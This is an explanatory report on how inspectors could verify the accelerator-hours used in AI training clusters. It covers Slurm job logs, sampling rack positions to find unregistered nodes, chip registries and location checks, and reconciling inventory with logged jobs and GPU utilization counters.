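How the log records spare nodes depends on where they are kept. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes training runs on the Aurora supercomputer that each start with extra nodes inside their own allocation, so unused spares would count as Allocated. Spares outside the job could appear as Idle, or as Allocated if a reservation holds them. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of cluster failures, also models a pool of spares that run other work until a training job needs them.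 The inspector would need the log for that other work.

A spare machine may do a little training while it waits. *TrainMover* (2024) describes standby machines that run up to three training steps in advance so that they can quickly take over any role in the job. This would explain a short burst of activity at the start of a run, but not activity that lasts all week.

### How much idle and down time is normal?

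Published rates come from quite different machines. Cui and colleagues studied Delta, a shared system at the University of Illinois. *BFTrainer* (2021) sampled the scheduler of the Summit supercomputer every ten seconds to find idle nodes. *DeepShare* (2026) and *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) measured how busy the GPUs were on two university clusters.

| Source | Size | Period | Finding |
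|---|---|---|---|
| Kokolis and colleagues | 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs | 11 months | 83% and 85% cluster utilization |
| *SIGMA* | 1,688 to 2,144 accelerators | March to July 2025 | Availability rose from 86.3% to 97.8%; effective utilization rose from 12.0% to 94.5% |
| Cui and colleagues | 1,168 GPUs | January 2022 to May 2024 | GPU nodes 99.5% available; average GPU utilization about 51% (A100), 40% (A40) and 20% (H100, newly installed) |
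| *BFTrainer* | About 4,700 nodes | Two weeks | 8.6% of node-hours idle |
| *DeepShare* | 219 GPUs | One week | 19.8% average compute utilization |
| Sheinberg and colleagues | 319 GPUs | Several months | Half of jobs kept the GPU's processing units under 5% busy on average |

On mature hardware, unplanned downtime of roughly 0.5 to 3 percent looks ordinary. *SIGMA*'s first month, with nearly 14 percent unavailable, suggests that downtime can be much higher on new hardware. Planned maintenance adds to these figures. UO RACS's *Scheduled Maintenance Windows*, from the University of Oregon, lists three shutdowns in 2025 totaling 192 hours, or 2.2 percent of the year.

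Unused time varies more. Kokolis and colleagues describe Meta's clusters as "fully loaded", yet 15 to 17 percent of their capacity went unused. On the example cluster, 17 percent would be 1,224,000 accelerator-hours, more than four times what 50 nodes supply in a month. GPUs can go unused even while people are waiting for them. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's clusters in which many GPUs were idle, but they were scattered across machines, lacked matching processors, were too far apart on the network, or were already reserved.

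A cluster devoted to one large training job has less room for such explanations. In July 2025 *SIGMA*'s cluster was 97.82 percent available and 94.45 percent utilized. The difference is exactly the 3.37 percent that the paper describes as reserved for backups. The label is plausible, but it covers all the available time that went unused, about 52,000 accelerator-hours a month. An inspector would want a list of the backup nodes before accepting it.

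The low figures from the universities measure how hard GPUs worked, so they don't show that jobs held few of them. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), a study of 756 GPUs over 31 days, separates GPUs that no job held from GPUs that a job held but didn't use. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) ignores the scheduler's state and calls a node idle if its GPU utilization stays below 5 percent for 30 minutes. Two operators who both report 15 percent idle time may therefore be measuring different things.

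### Records that would support each booking

A genuine failure usually leaves a series of records. Cui and colleagues traced one such failure on Delta. A component on a GPU stopped responding, and the system log recorded the error. Slurm's log then showed the user's job failing and an administrator draining the node. The node finished rebooting 23 hours after the drain began. An inspector could check that such records agree on the node and the times.

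Hardware repairs should leave more of a record. On *SIGMA*'s platform, when software diagnoses a hardware fault, it opens a ticket with the Azure team that runs the physical servers and attaches the diagnostic data. Azure withdraws the server, and the platform validates a replacement before lifting the cordon on the node. The node is a virtual machine, so it can return under the same name on different hardware, while the faulty server's accelerators drop out of the platform's records. Tickets therefore need the accelerators' serial numbers as well as the node's name.

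| Booking | Supporting records |
|---|---|
| Down | Failed health check or error message, time and reason of the drain, repair ticket, serial numbers of replaced parts, results of the test before return to service |
| PlannedDown, maintenance | Reservation with its flags and nodes, advance notice to users, work order, driver or firmware versions before and after |
| PlannedDown, FUTURE or POWERED_DOWN | Delivery and installation records, burn-in results, the management computer's record of when the server was on |
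| Planned | The waiting job's size and time limit, and its eventual start on those nodes |
| Idle | GPU utilization readings, login records, and a list of spares with the dates they replaced failed nodes |

Honest records will have gaps. Kokolis and colleagues could not attribute many hardware failures to a cause, and some nodes failed without triggering any health check, probably because they had stopped responding. A new check can also make a cluster suddenly look less healthy. In spring 2024, after Meta added a check for missing file systems, that fault became one of the main recorded causes of failure. The date of the change would explain a jump in hours booked as Down that might otherwise look suspicious.

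Idle time is the hardest to support with evidence, because nobody opens a ticket for it. That evidence has to come from measurements taken at the time, such as GPU utilization or the node's power draw.

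## How can inspectors find out which accelerators exist?

Slurm's total omits any node that isn't in its configuration, so an inspector needs a count of the hardware from another source. Suppose 30 of the example cluster's 1,250 nodes are missing from the configuration. Slurm's monthly total would then be 7,027,200 accelerator-hours instead of 7,200,000, which leaves out 172,800 accelerator-hours, or 2.4 percent of capacity.

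Several records outside Slurm should include these 30 nodes, though each has gaps of its own.

### Where else the servers appear

The counts in this table are invented. They show what an inspector might find at an honest site where nobody has added the last 30 nodes to Slurm.

| Source | Who controls it | Servers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase and shipment records | Supplier and operator each hold a copy | 1,262 | Second-hand or borrowed servers, purchases through another company, later moves |
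| Serial numbers | Manufacturer assigns them; operator's staff or software usually report them | Used for matching | Copied or altered numbers |
| Asset database | Operator | 1,250 | Anything that nobody entered |
| Management controllers | Operator | 1,246 | Broken or disconnected controllers, separate management networks |
| Switch-port map | Operator | 1,248 | Servers on another network or on none |
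| Physical count | Inspector, if the operator grants access | 1,250 | Closed rooms, unrecognized machines, anything moved before or after the visit |
| Slurm's configuration | Operator | 1,220 | Unregistered nodes |

The differences between the other sources are easy to explain. The operator returned eight faulty servers to the supplier and sent four to another site, so the shipment records list 12 extra. Four management controllers aren't responding, and technicians have unplugged two servers from the network for repair. The shortfall of 30 appears only in Slurm.

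The supplier's copy of the shipment records is valuable because the operator can't edit it, but it shows who bought a server, and the buyer may no longer have it. Erich Grunewald, who studies compute governance at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports GPUs legally into a third country, then relabels them and ships them on. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to as many as 10,000. The supplier's records would still list the first buyer, as they would after an ordinary second-hand sale.

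Serial numbers let an inspector match records to each other and to the hardware. Without them, two records with the same count of 1,250 might describe different servers, and an operator could show the same server twice. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that basic serial numbers would not stand up to deliberate cheating. Someone can copy a label, and anyone who controls the software can change the number it reports. A chip that signs messages with its own secret key would be harder to imitate, though it is unclear how well current chips would resist a determined state.

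An asset database lists each server's serial number, rack and owner, and staff are supposed to update it whenever something changes. Auditors call a continuously updated record like this a perpetual inventory. According to the auditing standard in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, differences between the record and the quantities on hand may mean the company's controls over changes aren't working. In a data center, the cause might be a technician who swapped two servers and forgot to record it. One such error means little, but 30 would make the inspector doubt the rest of the database.

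The management controller that turns a server on and off usually responds on its own network even when the server is off or isn't running Slurm, so scanning that network should find servers that Slurm doesn't list. The switch-port map records which server is connected to each network port. Training across many nodes needs a fast network, so an active port with no Slurm node connected to it is worth checking in person.

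Agreement between these sources is useful only if they are independent. Some operators generate Slurm's configuration from the asset database, so a server that nobody entered in the database would be missing from both. An inspector should therefore ask how each list was produced before treating matching lists as separate evidence.

### From list to floor, and from floor to list

Auditors have the same problem with goods in a warehouse. Under the standard, they attend the company's stock count, watch how the staff carry it out, inspect the goods and do their own test counts. Chartered Accountants Ireland says that in a test count the auditor can pick items from the company's records and look for them in the warehouse, or pick items in the warehouse and look for them in the records.

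Inspectors can find machines that exist only on paper by picking names from the operator's list and looking for them in the data center. For example, if Slurm still lists node0417, which the operator scrapped in January, an inspector who goes to its rack will find an empty space. Such entries matter because an operator could attribute declared work to a machine that doesn't exist while a real one did something else.

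An inspector can find unlisted machines by starting with the servers on the floor and checking them against the list. She picks a position in a rack, reads the server's serial number, and checks whether Slurm lists that server. To guard against copied labels, she can ask an administrator to run a short Slurm job that prints the serial number of the node Slurm lists for that server. If the printed number differs from the one on the label, the label is wrong.

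An inspector who samples servers from Slurm's list can't find any of the 30 unregistered nodes. Even if the inspector checked all 1,220 names on the list, every server would be in its place and nothing would appear to be missing.

Many inventories have relied on the first direction. In 1997, US audit agencies tested the recorded quantities of military equipment. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit*, 8 of the Navy's 11 asset categories passed the "existence test" within the agreed tolerances. The auditors took their Army sample from units' property records. Such a sample can show that a listed truck is missing, but it can't by itself reveal a truck that the records omit.

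According to a US audit report on the tax authority's property, reproduced by Tax Notes, staff compare the property on hand with the records and should also search the building for items missing from the records. For distant offices, they sometimes do a remote inventory instead, emailing each item's listed contact to ask whether the item is still in use. This method misses unlisted items because they have no listed contact to email. An inspector who checks a data center remotely by querying the nodes on a list would likewise miss any unlisted nodes.

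When records are bad enough, auditors count everything instead of taking a sample. After auditing the US Senate's furniture program, the inspector general for the Architect of the Capitol, the agency that maintains the Capitol, recommended a complete count that checks records against items and items against records ("book to floor and floor to book"). A complete count is realistic for one cluster. At three minutes per server, counting 1,250 servers would take about 63 hours of work, compared with five hours for a sample of 100.

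### How many rack positions to check

Suppose the inspector chooses 100 of the 1,250 rack positions at random. Each unregistered node has an 8 percent chance of being in the sample and a 92 percent chance of being missed. If these outcomes were independent for the 30 nodes, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.92 to the power of 30, or 8.2 percent.

They aren't quite independent, because the inspector never picks the same position twice. Once one node has escaped, only 1,149 of the remaining 1,249 positions are outside the sample. The exact probability of missing all the unregistered nodes is

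P(miss) = C(N − U, n) / C(N, n)

where N is the number of positions, U is the number of unregistered nodes, n is the number of positions checked, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With N = 1,250, U = 30 and n = 100, this equals 1,150/1,250 × 1,149/1,249 × … × 1,121/1,221, which has 30 factors and comes to 7.9 percent. Checking 118 positions would bring the probability below 5 percent, and 176 would bring it below 1 percent.

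| Unregistered nodes | Share of capacity | Chance of missing all, 100 positions | Chance of missing all, 200 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 92.0% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 65.9% | 41.8% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 43.3% | 17.4% |
| 30 | 2.4% | 7.9% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 4.0% | 1.4% | 0.01% |

Sampling is therefore likely to detect unregistered nodes if there are many, but may miss them if there are only a few. Finding even one would justify counting every node in the building.

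The formula depends on several assumptions, and the result can change a lot when they fail. One is that the inspector can reach every position. If 15 of the 30 nodes are in a room she can't enter, and she spreads her 100 checks over the other 1,235 positions, the chance of finding nothing rises to 28 percent. If all 30 are in that room, she is certain to find nothing. The list of positions also has to be complete, so she should make it by walking through the building instead of relying on the operator's floor plan.

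She also has to choose positions one at a time. Choosing whole racks would be quicker, but it is more likely to miss all the unregistered nodes, because engineers install new servers in batches and the nodes are therefore likely to be next to each other. Suppose each rack holds five servers and the 30 nodes fill six racks. Checking 20 random racks covers the same 100 positions but has a 60 percent chance of missing every unregistered node.

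The 8 percent also assumes that she correctly identifies the nodes she inspects. If she recognizes an unregistered node only half the time, perhaps because it carries a copied label, the 8 percent becomes about 29 percent. She also needs to identify the accelerators inside, because servers that look alike from outside can hold different numbers of them. She would want to open a few servers and compare the contents with Slurm's figure for each node.

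Finally, the inspector should take a signed copy of Slurm's node list before choosing which positions to check. Otherwise, an administrator who learned which racks she had chosen could add their servers to Slurm within minutes. Her count also covers only one day, so she needs the dates on which servers arrived and left to calculate a month's accelerator-hours.

Inspectors can add targeted checks to the random ones. *Information Technology Assets* (2023), by the inspector general of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommended that if GAO replaced its full annual inventory with a sample, it should focus the sample on the highest-risk assets. In a data center, those might be recently built rooms, or servers that appear in the switch-port map but not in Slurm. But an inspector who visited only places that some record pointed to would never find a server that every record omits, so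 it makes sense to check 100 random positions as well.

### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry would try to cover accelerators in every building, which a count of one building can't do. In Scher and Thiergart's version, owners report each chip and its location to a central regulator, and every sale requires an update with the new owner and location. They think governments could set this up in less than a year, assuming very strong political support. Baker and colleagues consider registering individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary, since owners could declare whole clusters instead.

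Inspectors would then visit the declared data centers and check that a random sample of the expected chips was there. This list-to-floor test is mainly meant to confirm that declared chips haven't left. Inspectors who looked only for the expected chips could miss a rack of unexpected ones, so they would also need to count everything in the room.

Checking from the list to the floor is much more powerful if the list starts at the factory. Baker and colleagues propose checking the owners and locations of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction, using inspections, possibly cameras, and identifiers that are hard to forge. A chip that has gone to a hidden site will be missing from its declared site. Suppose manufacturers have registered a million chips and 5,000 of them are at undeclared sites. The chance that 600 random checks all turn out fine is 0.995^600, or about 5 percent.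 Inspectors could learn that something was wrong without knowing where the hidden sites were.

Some missing chips will have an innocent explanation, such as a repair or a delivery still on its way, so inspectors would need to ask about each one before accusing anyone. The bigger weakness is hardware that already exists. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly 4 million data center GPUs in 2023, before any such registry existed. Owners might register many of these afterwards, but a cheat would presumably leave out the ones it meant to use in secret. New chips are easier to track because few factories make the most advanced ones; Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20.

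Inspectors can also check a chip's location from a distance. As Transformer explains, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A slow reply doesn't prove the chip is far away, because a busy network also causes delays. Researchers have demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100. But if someone extracted the chip's secret key, another machine could answer in its place.

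Such a check may be able to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which rack it is in. It would not show whether the chip's server is in Slurm. It also cannot discover a chip that is switched off or cut off from the outside network, unless a registry lists that chip as one that should have responded.

The United States has come close to requiring something like this for exports. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. By November it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The latest report, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, from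 early December, says that House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the measure in the final defense bill, and that the last committee chairman whose approval it needed had given it. Congress had not yet published or passed the final bill, so the act was not yet law. Its chances look good, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. These measures would be of limited use to an inspector. Chips that stay in the United States fall outside the export requirement. For a cluster abroad, the mechanism might confirm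 that 10,000 accelerators were in the right country, including the 240 in unregistered nodes, but the inspector would still have to compare them with Slurm's list separately.

NVIDIA has already begun tracking chips on its own, although an industry group to which it belongs had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30, 2026, it began requiring "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses server measurements and communication delays to judge whether chips are in authorized places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, and that NVIDIA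 will also inspect some customers' sites after delivery. If the estimate for 2023 is right, 100,000 is about 2.5 percent of what NVIDIA shipped in that year alone.

### Hidden rooms and hidden sites

The IAEA checks the design of nuclear facilities, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure that they have no concealed rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers. An inspector could measure the rooms, compare them with the plans, and trace power cables and cooling pipes to where they end. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, so a room with 30 nodes would need about 290 kilowatts. That is too much for an ordinary storeroom but only a small part of what the whole example cluster uses. The inspector would have to come back after any later building work.

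Design checks start from a building that the inspector knows about, and a separate hidden site is harder to find. Satellites can photograph construction, and infrared images may show that a building stays warm day and night, but inspectors can't readily use either to tell an AI data center from other data centers. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts, so a state would have many ordinary-looking places to put a cluster of that size.

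A hidden project also doesn't need to be in one place. Developers are getting better at training a model across distant data centers, and 20 sites with 5,000 accelerators each could supply 100,000. Scher and Thiergart think that a government determined to cheat would accept a cost increase of, say, 30 percent to split the work this way. They expect a search for secret data centers to work reasonably well only for very large ones, with more than 50,000 chips. For smaller ones, they recommend tracking the chips. This seems right to me only if the tracking begins at the factory, because a registry that relies on owners' reports has the same gap as the operator's asset database.

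People can reveal sites that imagery misses. A hidden site needs builders, electricians and suppliers of specialized equipment, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data center, which satellites would struggle to see. The owner might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and its employees could report the job. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a separate bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* puts the reward at 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. The bill still needed House approval.

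An operator can also use accelerators that it doesn't own. The Standard notes that some Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries instead of buying chips, and the rented machines belong in the inventory of whoever runs that data center. If an inspector finds all 1,250 servers in the example building and adds the missing 30 to the list, she has established that this cluster could supply 7,200,000 accelerator-hours in the month, but not whether the operator has a second cluster in another country.

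## How are inventory hours reconciled with logged jobs?

The floor count gives the number of accelerator-hours available in the month, 7,200,000, which is then compared with records of what each accelerator was doing. Baker and colleagues call this comparison compute accounting. Earlier papers used the term for estimating how much compute a customer's work consumed, but Baker and colleagues use it for checking whether declared uses explain nearly everything the hardware did. They consider chip-hours a fairly coarse unit, but one that is easy to count and that the industry already uses for billing.

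### Sites, dates and clocks

The inspector starts by writing down which buildings and which hours the account covers. If a site has linked several clusters into a federation, a Slurm report includes all of them by default, so it may cover more than one building. The reports also cover only whole hours. Slurm rounds the start of the period up and the end down, so a request for 10:20 to 14:40 returns figures for 11:00 to 14:00.

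She should also convert every timestamp to UTC, which has no daylight saving. In local time, the month when clocks go forward is an hour short. With 10,000 accelerators, that removes 10,000 accelerator-hours, or 0.14 percent of the month's total.

She then works out the inventory total. No hardware arrived or left in the example month, so each accelerator contributes 720 hours.

Next she asks for records from every system that can allocate an accelerator. These include Slurm, Kubernetes, any scheduler a team runs on its own nodes, the system that provisions bare-metal servers, and the maintenance tickets. She turns each record into an interval with an accelerator's serial number, a start time, an end time and a use.

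The inspector needs serial numbers because an accelerator's other identifiers can change. SchedMD's *Generic Resource (GRES) Scheduling* explains that Linux and NVIDIA's software number a server's GPUs separately, and that the match between the two sets of numbers can change when the server restarts after hardware work. An inspector who relied on these numbers could compare one accelerator's job with another's measurements.

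Mismatched clocks cause a similar problem. If the monitoring system's clock ran five minutes ahead of Slurm's, the last five minutes of every job would seem to happen after the job had ended. If 20,000 jobs a month each held one node and left it idle afterward, the measurements would show about 13,300 accelerator-hours of use outside logged jobs each month, although nothing improper had happened.

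The inspector can measure the difference with a test. *Profiling*, part of the manual for NVIDIA's GPU monitoring software, describes a small program that puts a known load on a GPU so that administrators can check their readings. She could ask for a ten-minute Slurm job that runs this program on a particular accelerator, then see when the load appears in the monitoring data and under which serial number.

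### One accelerator's day

The intervals will overlap, because several systems may record the same event. The table shows invented records for one accelerator on one day.

| Record | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm job 50211 | 00:00 to 09:00 | 9 h |
| Slurm node state: drained, "GPU error" | 09:00 to 14:00 | 5 h |
| Repair ticket | 09:20 to 13:40 | 4 h 20 min |
| Slurm placeholder job for a Kubernetes pod | 14:00 to 20:00 | 6 h |
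| Kubernetes record of the same pod | 14:00 to 20:00 | 6 h |
| Slurm node state: idle | 20:00 to 24:00 | 4 h |

These lengths add up to more than 34 hours, so the inspector can't just total them. She has to go through the day in order and give each minute exactly one label. The pod's six hours count once, although two systems recorded them. The repair ticket adds no time, but because of it the five drained hours count as documented downtime.

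She then compares the labels with the accelerator's utilization readings. The readings show activity during the job and the pod, as expected, and from 11:00 to 13:30, which fits a test after the repair. They also show activity from 22:00 to 23:00, when Slurm listed the node as idle. The day therefore consists of 9 hours of a Slurm job, 5 of documented downtime, 6 of a pod, 3 of documented idle time, and 1 unexplained hour.

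A program would do this for all 10,000 accelerators. The inspector should keep the results for each one, because in a monthly total, an hour counted twice on one accelerator would cancel an hour missing from another.

### The ledger for the month

As a formula, the unexplained remainder is:

R = H − J − I − D − M

H is the total accelerator-hours from the inventory. J is the time that logged jobs held accelerators, counting each accelerator once. I is idle time with no measured activity, including time when Slurm held nodes empty for a larger job. D is documented downtime, and M is documented maintenance.

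Slurm's report covers 7,027,200 accelerator-hours on the 1,220 nodes it lists. Jobs used 5,900,000 of those hours, or 84 percent. Slurm classifies the rest as down, maintenance, planned or idle time, so its figures alone leave no hours unaccounted for.

| Entry | Slurm's report | Inspector's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 7,027,200 | 7,200,000 |
| Logged jobs (J) | 5,900,000 | 5,900,000 |
| Idle and planned (I) | 782,960 | 742,960 |
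| Down (D) | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| Maintenance, one day on 1,220 nodes (M) | 234,240 | 234,240 |
| Remainder (R) | 0 | 212,800 |

The inspector's ledger differs from Slurm's report in two entries. Her total is 172,800 hours higher because it includes the 30 unregistered nodes. Her idle time is 40,000 hours lower because the accelerators were active for that many of the hours Slurm labeled idle. The remainder is 172,800 + 40,000 = 212,800 accelerator-hours, or 3.0 percent of the inventory total.

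The unregistered nodes ran for at most 172,800 accelerator-hours, and they might have been switched off all month. Utilization readings could help narrow this down, since operators usually run a monitoring program on every node, whether or not Slurm lists it. If the 30 nodes send readings, the inspector can see when they were busy. If they send none, there is another discrepancy to explain, between the inventory and the monitoring records, which should cover the same nodes.

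Delivery notes and test results might explain some of the time. For example, if they showed that engineers spent the first two weeks testing all 30 nodes, 80,640 hours would move to maintenance and 92,160 would stay in the remainder.

The 40,000 hours are different because the measurements show that accelerators were running something. That equals about 56 accelerators, or seven full nodes, running all month. An inspector would sort these hours by node and time to look for a pattern, such as the same nodes running every night. She would then check login records and look for Kubernetes pods that had no placeholder job in Slurm.

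Some of the activity might belong to logged jobs. In the SchedMD support ticket *Oversubscribe gpu gres (maybe with --overlap?)* (2021), an engineer warns that any job can use any GPU on its node unless the site restricts each job to its own devices. On a node with eight GPUs, a job that requested two could therefore run on all eight, and Slurm would count the other six as idle. If the site doesn't enforce this restriction, the inspector should check which jobs were running on the same node before treating the activity as unlogged.

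### Errors in an honest log

If the inspector had just multiplied each job's running time by its number of accelerators and added up the results, she would have got 6,039,840 hours for logged jobs instead of 5,900,000.

| Correction | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Sum of all job records | 6,039,840 |
| Part of a job that ran before the month began | −38,400 |
| First run of a job that restarted after a failure | +2,560 |
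| Time after a job ended, because its end time was missing | −96,000 |
| Accelerators that two jobs held at once | −8,000 |
| Logged jobs | 5,900,000 |

With the uncorrected sum, the remainder would have been only 72,960 hours, or 1.0 percent. Three of these four errors overstated the jobs' hours and hid most of the gap. A record that is too long can distort the account more than a missing one, though inspectors may be tempted to look mainly for missing records.

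The first correction is for jobs that cross the month's boundaries, such as a 100-node job that started 48 hours before the month began. Slurm includes the hours outside the month unless the inspector turns on an option that cuts jobs off at the start and end of the requested period. Filtering by node causes the opposite error. Slurm then returns only jobs that started within the period, so it omits this job, including the hours that do belong to the month. SchedMD says the node filter is also unreliable if administrators added or removed nodes while jobs were running.

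If two jobs each use four of a node's eight accelerators, each job's record lists one node, so multiplying nodes by eight would count 16 accelerators instead of eight. SchedMD has removed node usage from its utilization report and tells administrators to count processors instead. The inspector should use the accelerators listed in each job's record. Even these can overlap if the site lets jobs share an accelerator, as in the last correction, where two jobs held the same 80 accelerators for 100 hours.

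If the database never receives a job's end time, the job appears to keep running. In the table, a job on 50 nodes ran for ten hours and finished at the end of the 20th, but its record stayed open until the end of the month, which added 96,000 accelerator-hours.

Jacobsen (2017), in *sacctmgr show runawayjobs not finding runawayjobs*, reported that Edison, a supercomputer at the US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, appeared to have delivered twice its maximum possible hours in one day. Slurm's central program had crashed, and several jobs had no end time. One of them, on 5,000 nodes, appeared to have been running for about 36 hours, until Jacobsen entered an end time that shortened its recorded run to six and a half minutes.

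Jacobsen noticed the problem because the job was so large. A missing end time on a four-node job would have been much harder to spot. Slurm has a command for finding such "runaway" jobs, but it checked only jobs marked as running or pending, and these were marked as completed. Jacobsen corrected the times by editing the database directly. That was a reasonable repair, but an inspector would want a list of such edits and the evidence for each new time, since someone could change a true record in the same way.

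The official repair can also introduce an error. According to SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the repair sets a job's end time to its submission, eligibility or start time, whichever is latest. For a normal job that is the start time, so the job's recorded length falls to zero. In the example, the repair would remove the 96,000 false hours but also the 4,000 hours that the job used. Those 4,000 hours would then look like activity on idle accelerators and inflate the remainder.

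**Deleted records.** Slurm keeps job records indefinitely unless the site sets a time limit. Slurm then deletes individual records when they reach that limit, but it can keep the totals for longer. SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf* says that Slurm doesn't archive the deleted records by default. An inspector who arrives too late might learn that jobs used 5,900,000 hours but have no way to find out whose jobs they were. Records of node failures have a separate limit, so the evidence for downtime can disappear at a different time from the job records.

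Records can also fail to reach the database. Slurm's central program holds updates in a queue when the database isn't responding. In SchedMD's support ticket *Hundreds of "runaway" jobs* (2019), an engineer explains that if the program's log contains a message about discarding requests from a full queue, the site has "definitely lost database updates". The site in the ticket couldn't check properly because its logs went back only to December 9, and its latest runaway job dated from December 3.

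Suppose technicians replace 40 faulty accelerators in the middle of a 30-day month. An inventory that lists both the old and new accelerators for the whole month would add 28,800 nonexistent accelerator-hours, and the remainder would grow by the same amount. Installation and removal dates for each serial number prevent this error, because the old accelerators count only until they are removed and the new ones only from when they are installed. If the slots were empty for three days, the total falls by 2,880 accelerator-hours.

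Some NVIDIA GPUs can be split into as many as seven parts, and Slurm can treat each part as a whole GPU. SchedMD's manual gives an example of a server with two GPUs, one of them split in two, which Slurm lists as having three. In an extreme case, a node with eight accelerators, each split seven ways, would appear to have 56, and its accelerator-hours for a 30-day month would rise from 5,760 to 40,320. The inspector has to convert the parts back to physical chips and decide beforehand whether a chip with one busy part counts as one accelerator or a fraction of one. The simplest rule is to count it as one, because the ledger is meant to show whether a job held any part of the chip.

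Slurm can also give jobs a percentage of a GPU. It records this as a separate resource, "mps", so an inspector who added up only the whole-GPU entries would miss these jobs and find busy accelerators with no apparent owner.

### What the utilization counters measure

Much of the ledger depends on deciding whether an accelerator was active, which is usually measured by GPU utilization. NVIDIA's support staff, quoted in the forum post *GPU utilization*, define this as the percentage of time in the last sample period when at least one kernel was executing. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and the sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second. The post also reports that readings on a single GPU jumped between roughly 0 and 100 percent, "almost like a binary", for both large and small models.

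A GPU utilization of 100 percent therefore means that something was running the whole time, but it doesn't show how much of the chip was in use. NVIDIA's A100 has 108 processing units called streaming multiprocessors. A kernel that kept just one of them busy would produce a reading of 100 percent while using less than 1 percent of the chip. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* notes that the figure can also stay high while a program is only synchronizing with others.

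NVIDIA provides more detailed counters. The table describes the most useful ones.

| Counter | What it measures | Why a high reading doesn't mean full output |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Share of time with at least one kernel running | The kernel may use a tiny part of the chip |
| SM activity | Share of time the multiprocessors had work assigned, averaged over all of them | Work that is waiting for data counts as active |
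| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the units for matrix arithmetic were active | The results may be repeats of earlier calculations, or a test |
| Memory bandwidth use | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's memory | Moving data isn't arithmetic; about 80% is the practical maximum |

NVIDIA says that streaming multiprocessor (SM) activity of at least 80 percent is necessary, but not sufficient, for using a GPU well. SM activity is an average, so a reading of 20 percent could mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors worked the whole time or that all of them worked a fifth of the time. Utilization figures also depend on the period measured. In an example from NVIDIA, the same workload had 70 percent utilization over its whole running time and 77 percent during its busy periods.

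The crude figure is quite good for finding work on "idle" accelerators, because it rises when anything is running. It also rises during automatic health checks, so the inspector might ignore activity that lasts only a few minutes. She counts the time an accelerator was active. If the 40,000 hours had an average SM activity of 30 percent, she would still enter 40,000, not 12,000, since the accelerators were in use throughout.

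Slurm's own utilization figures need particular care. The usage reports print zeros instead of these figures, and the job records give peak values, so a job that was busy for one minute out of 42 hours could show 100. Slurm also adds these peaks across a job's tasks, so in an example from SchedMD's manual, two tasks on two GPUs produce a total of 200. Slurm provides no utilization figures for partitioned GPUs, although NVIDIA's monitoring software can measure each part.

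### From activity to arithmetic

None of these counters reveals whether a logged job needed all the hours it held. Baker and colleagues suggest a way to estimate this from the work that the operator declares:

hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU)

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into operations the model requires. It excludes repeated calculations, which training software often does on purpose because redoing a calculation can be faster than fetching its result from memory. A related measure, hardware FLOP utilization, includes the repeats.

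The researcher's 16-node training job took up 5,376 accelerator-hours. Suppose she declares that training her model took 7.2 × 10²¹ operations, and that each accelerator has a peak of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour. If the inspector assumes an MFU of 50 percent, the declared training accounts for 4,000 hours. The job could have spent the other 1,376 hours on something undeclared, but the training could equally have run at 37 percent of peak instead of 50, which would not be unusual.

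Baker and colleagues say that training commonly reaches an MFU of about 50 percent, but that AI chip utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and software. They want the inspector to assume a high MFU, so that a cheat can't gain hidden compute by being more efficient than expected. Honest operators with slow software then can't account for all their hours. They suggest assuming an MFU that operators can achieve in practice, and helping those who fall short to reach it.

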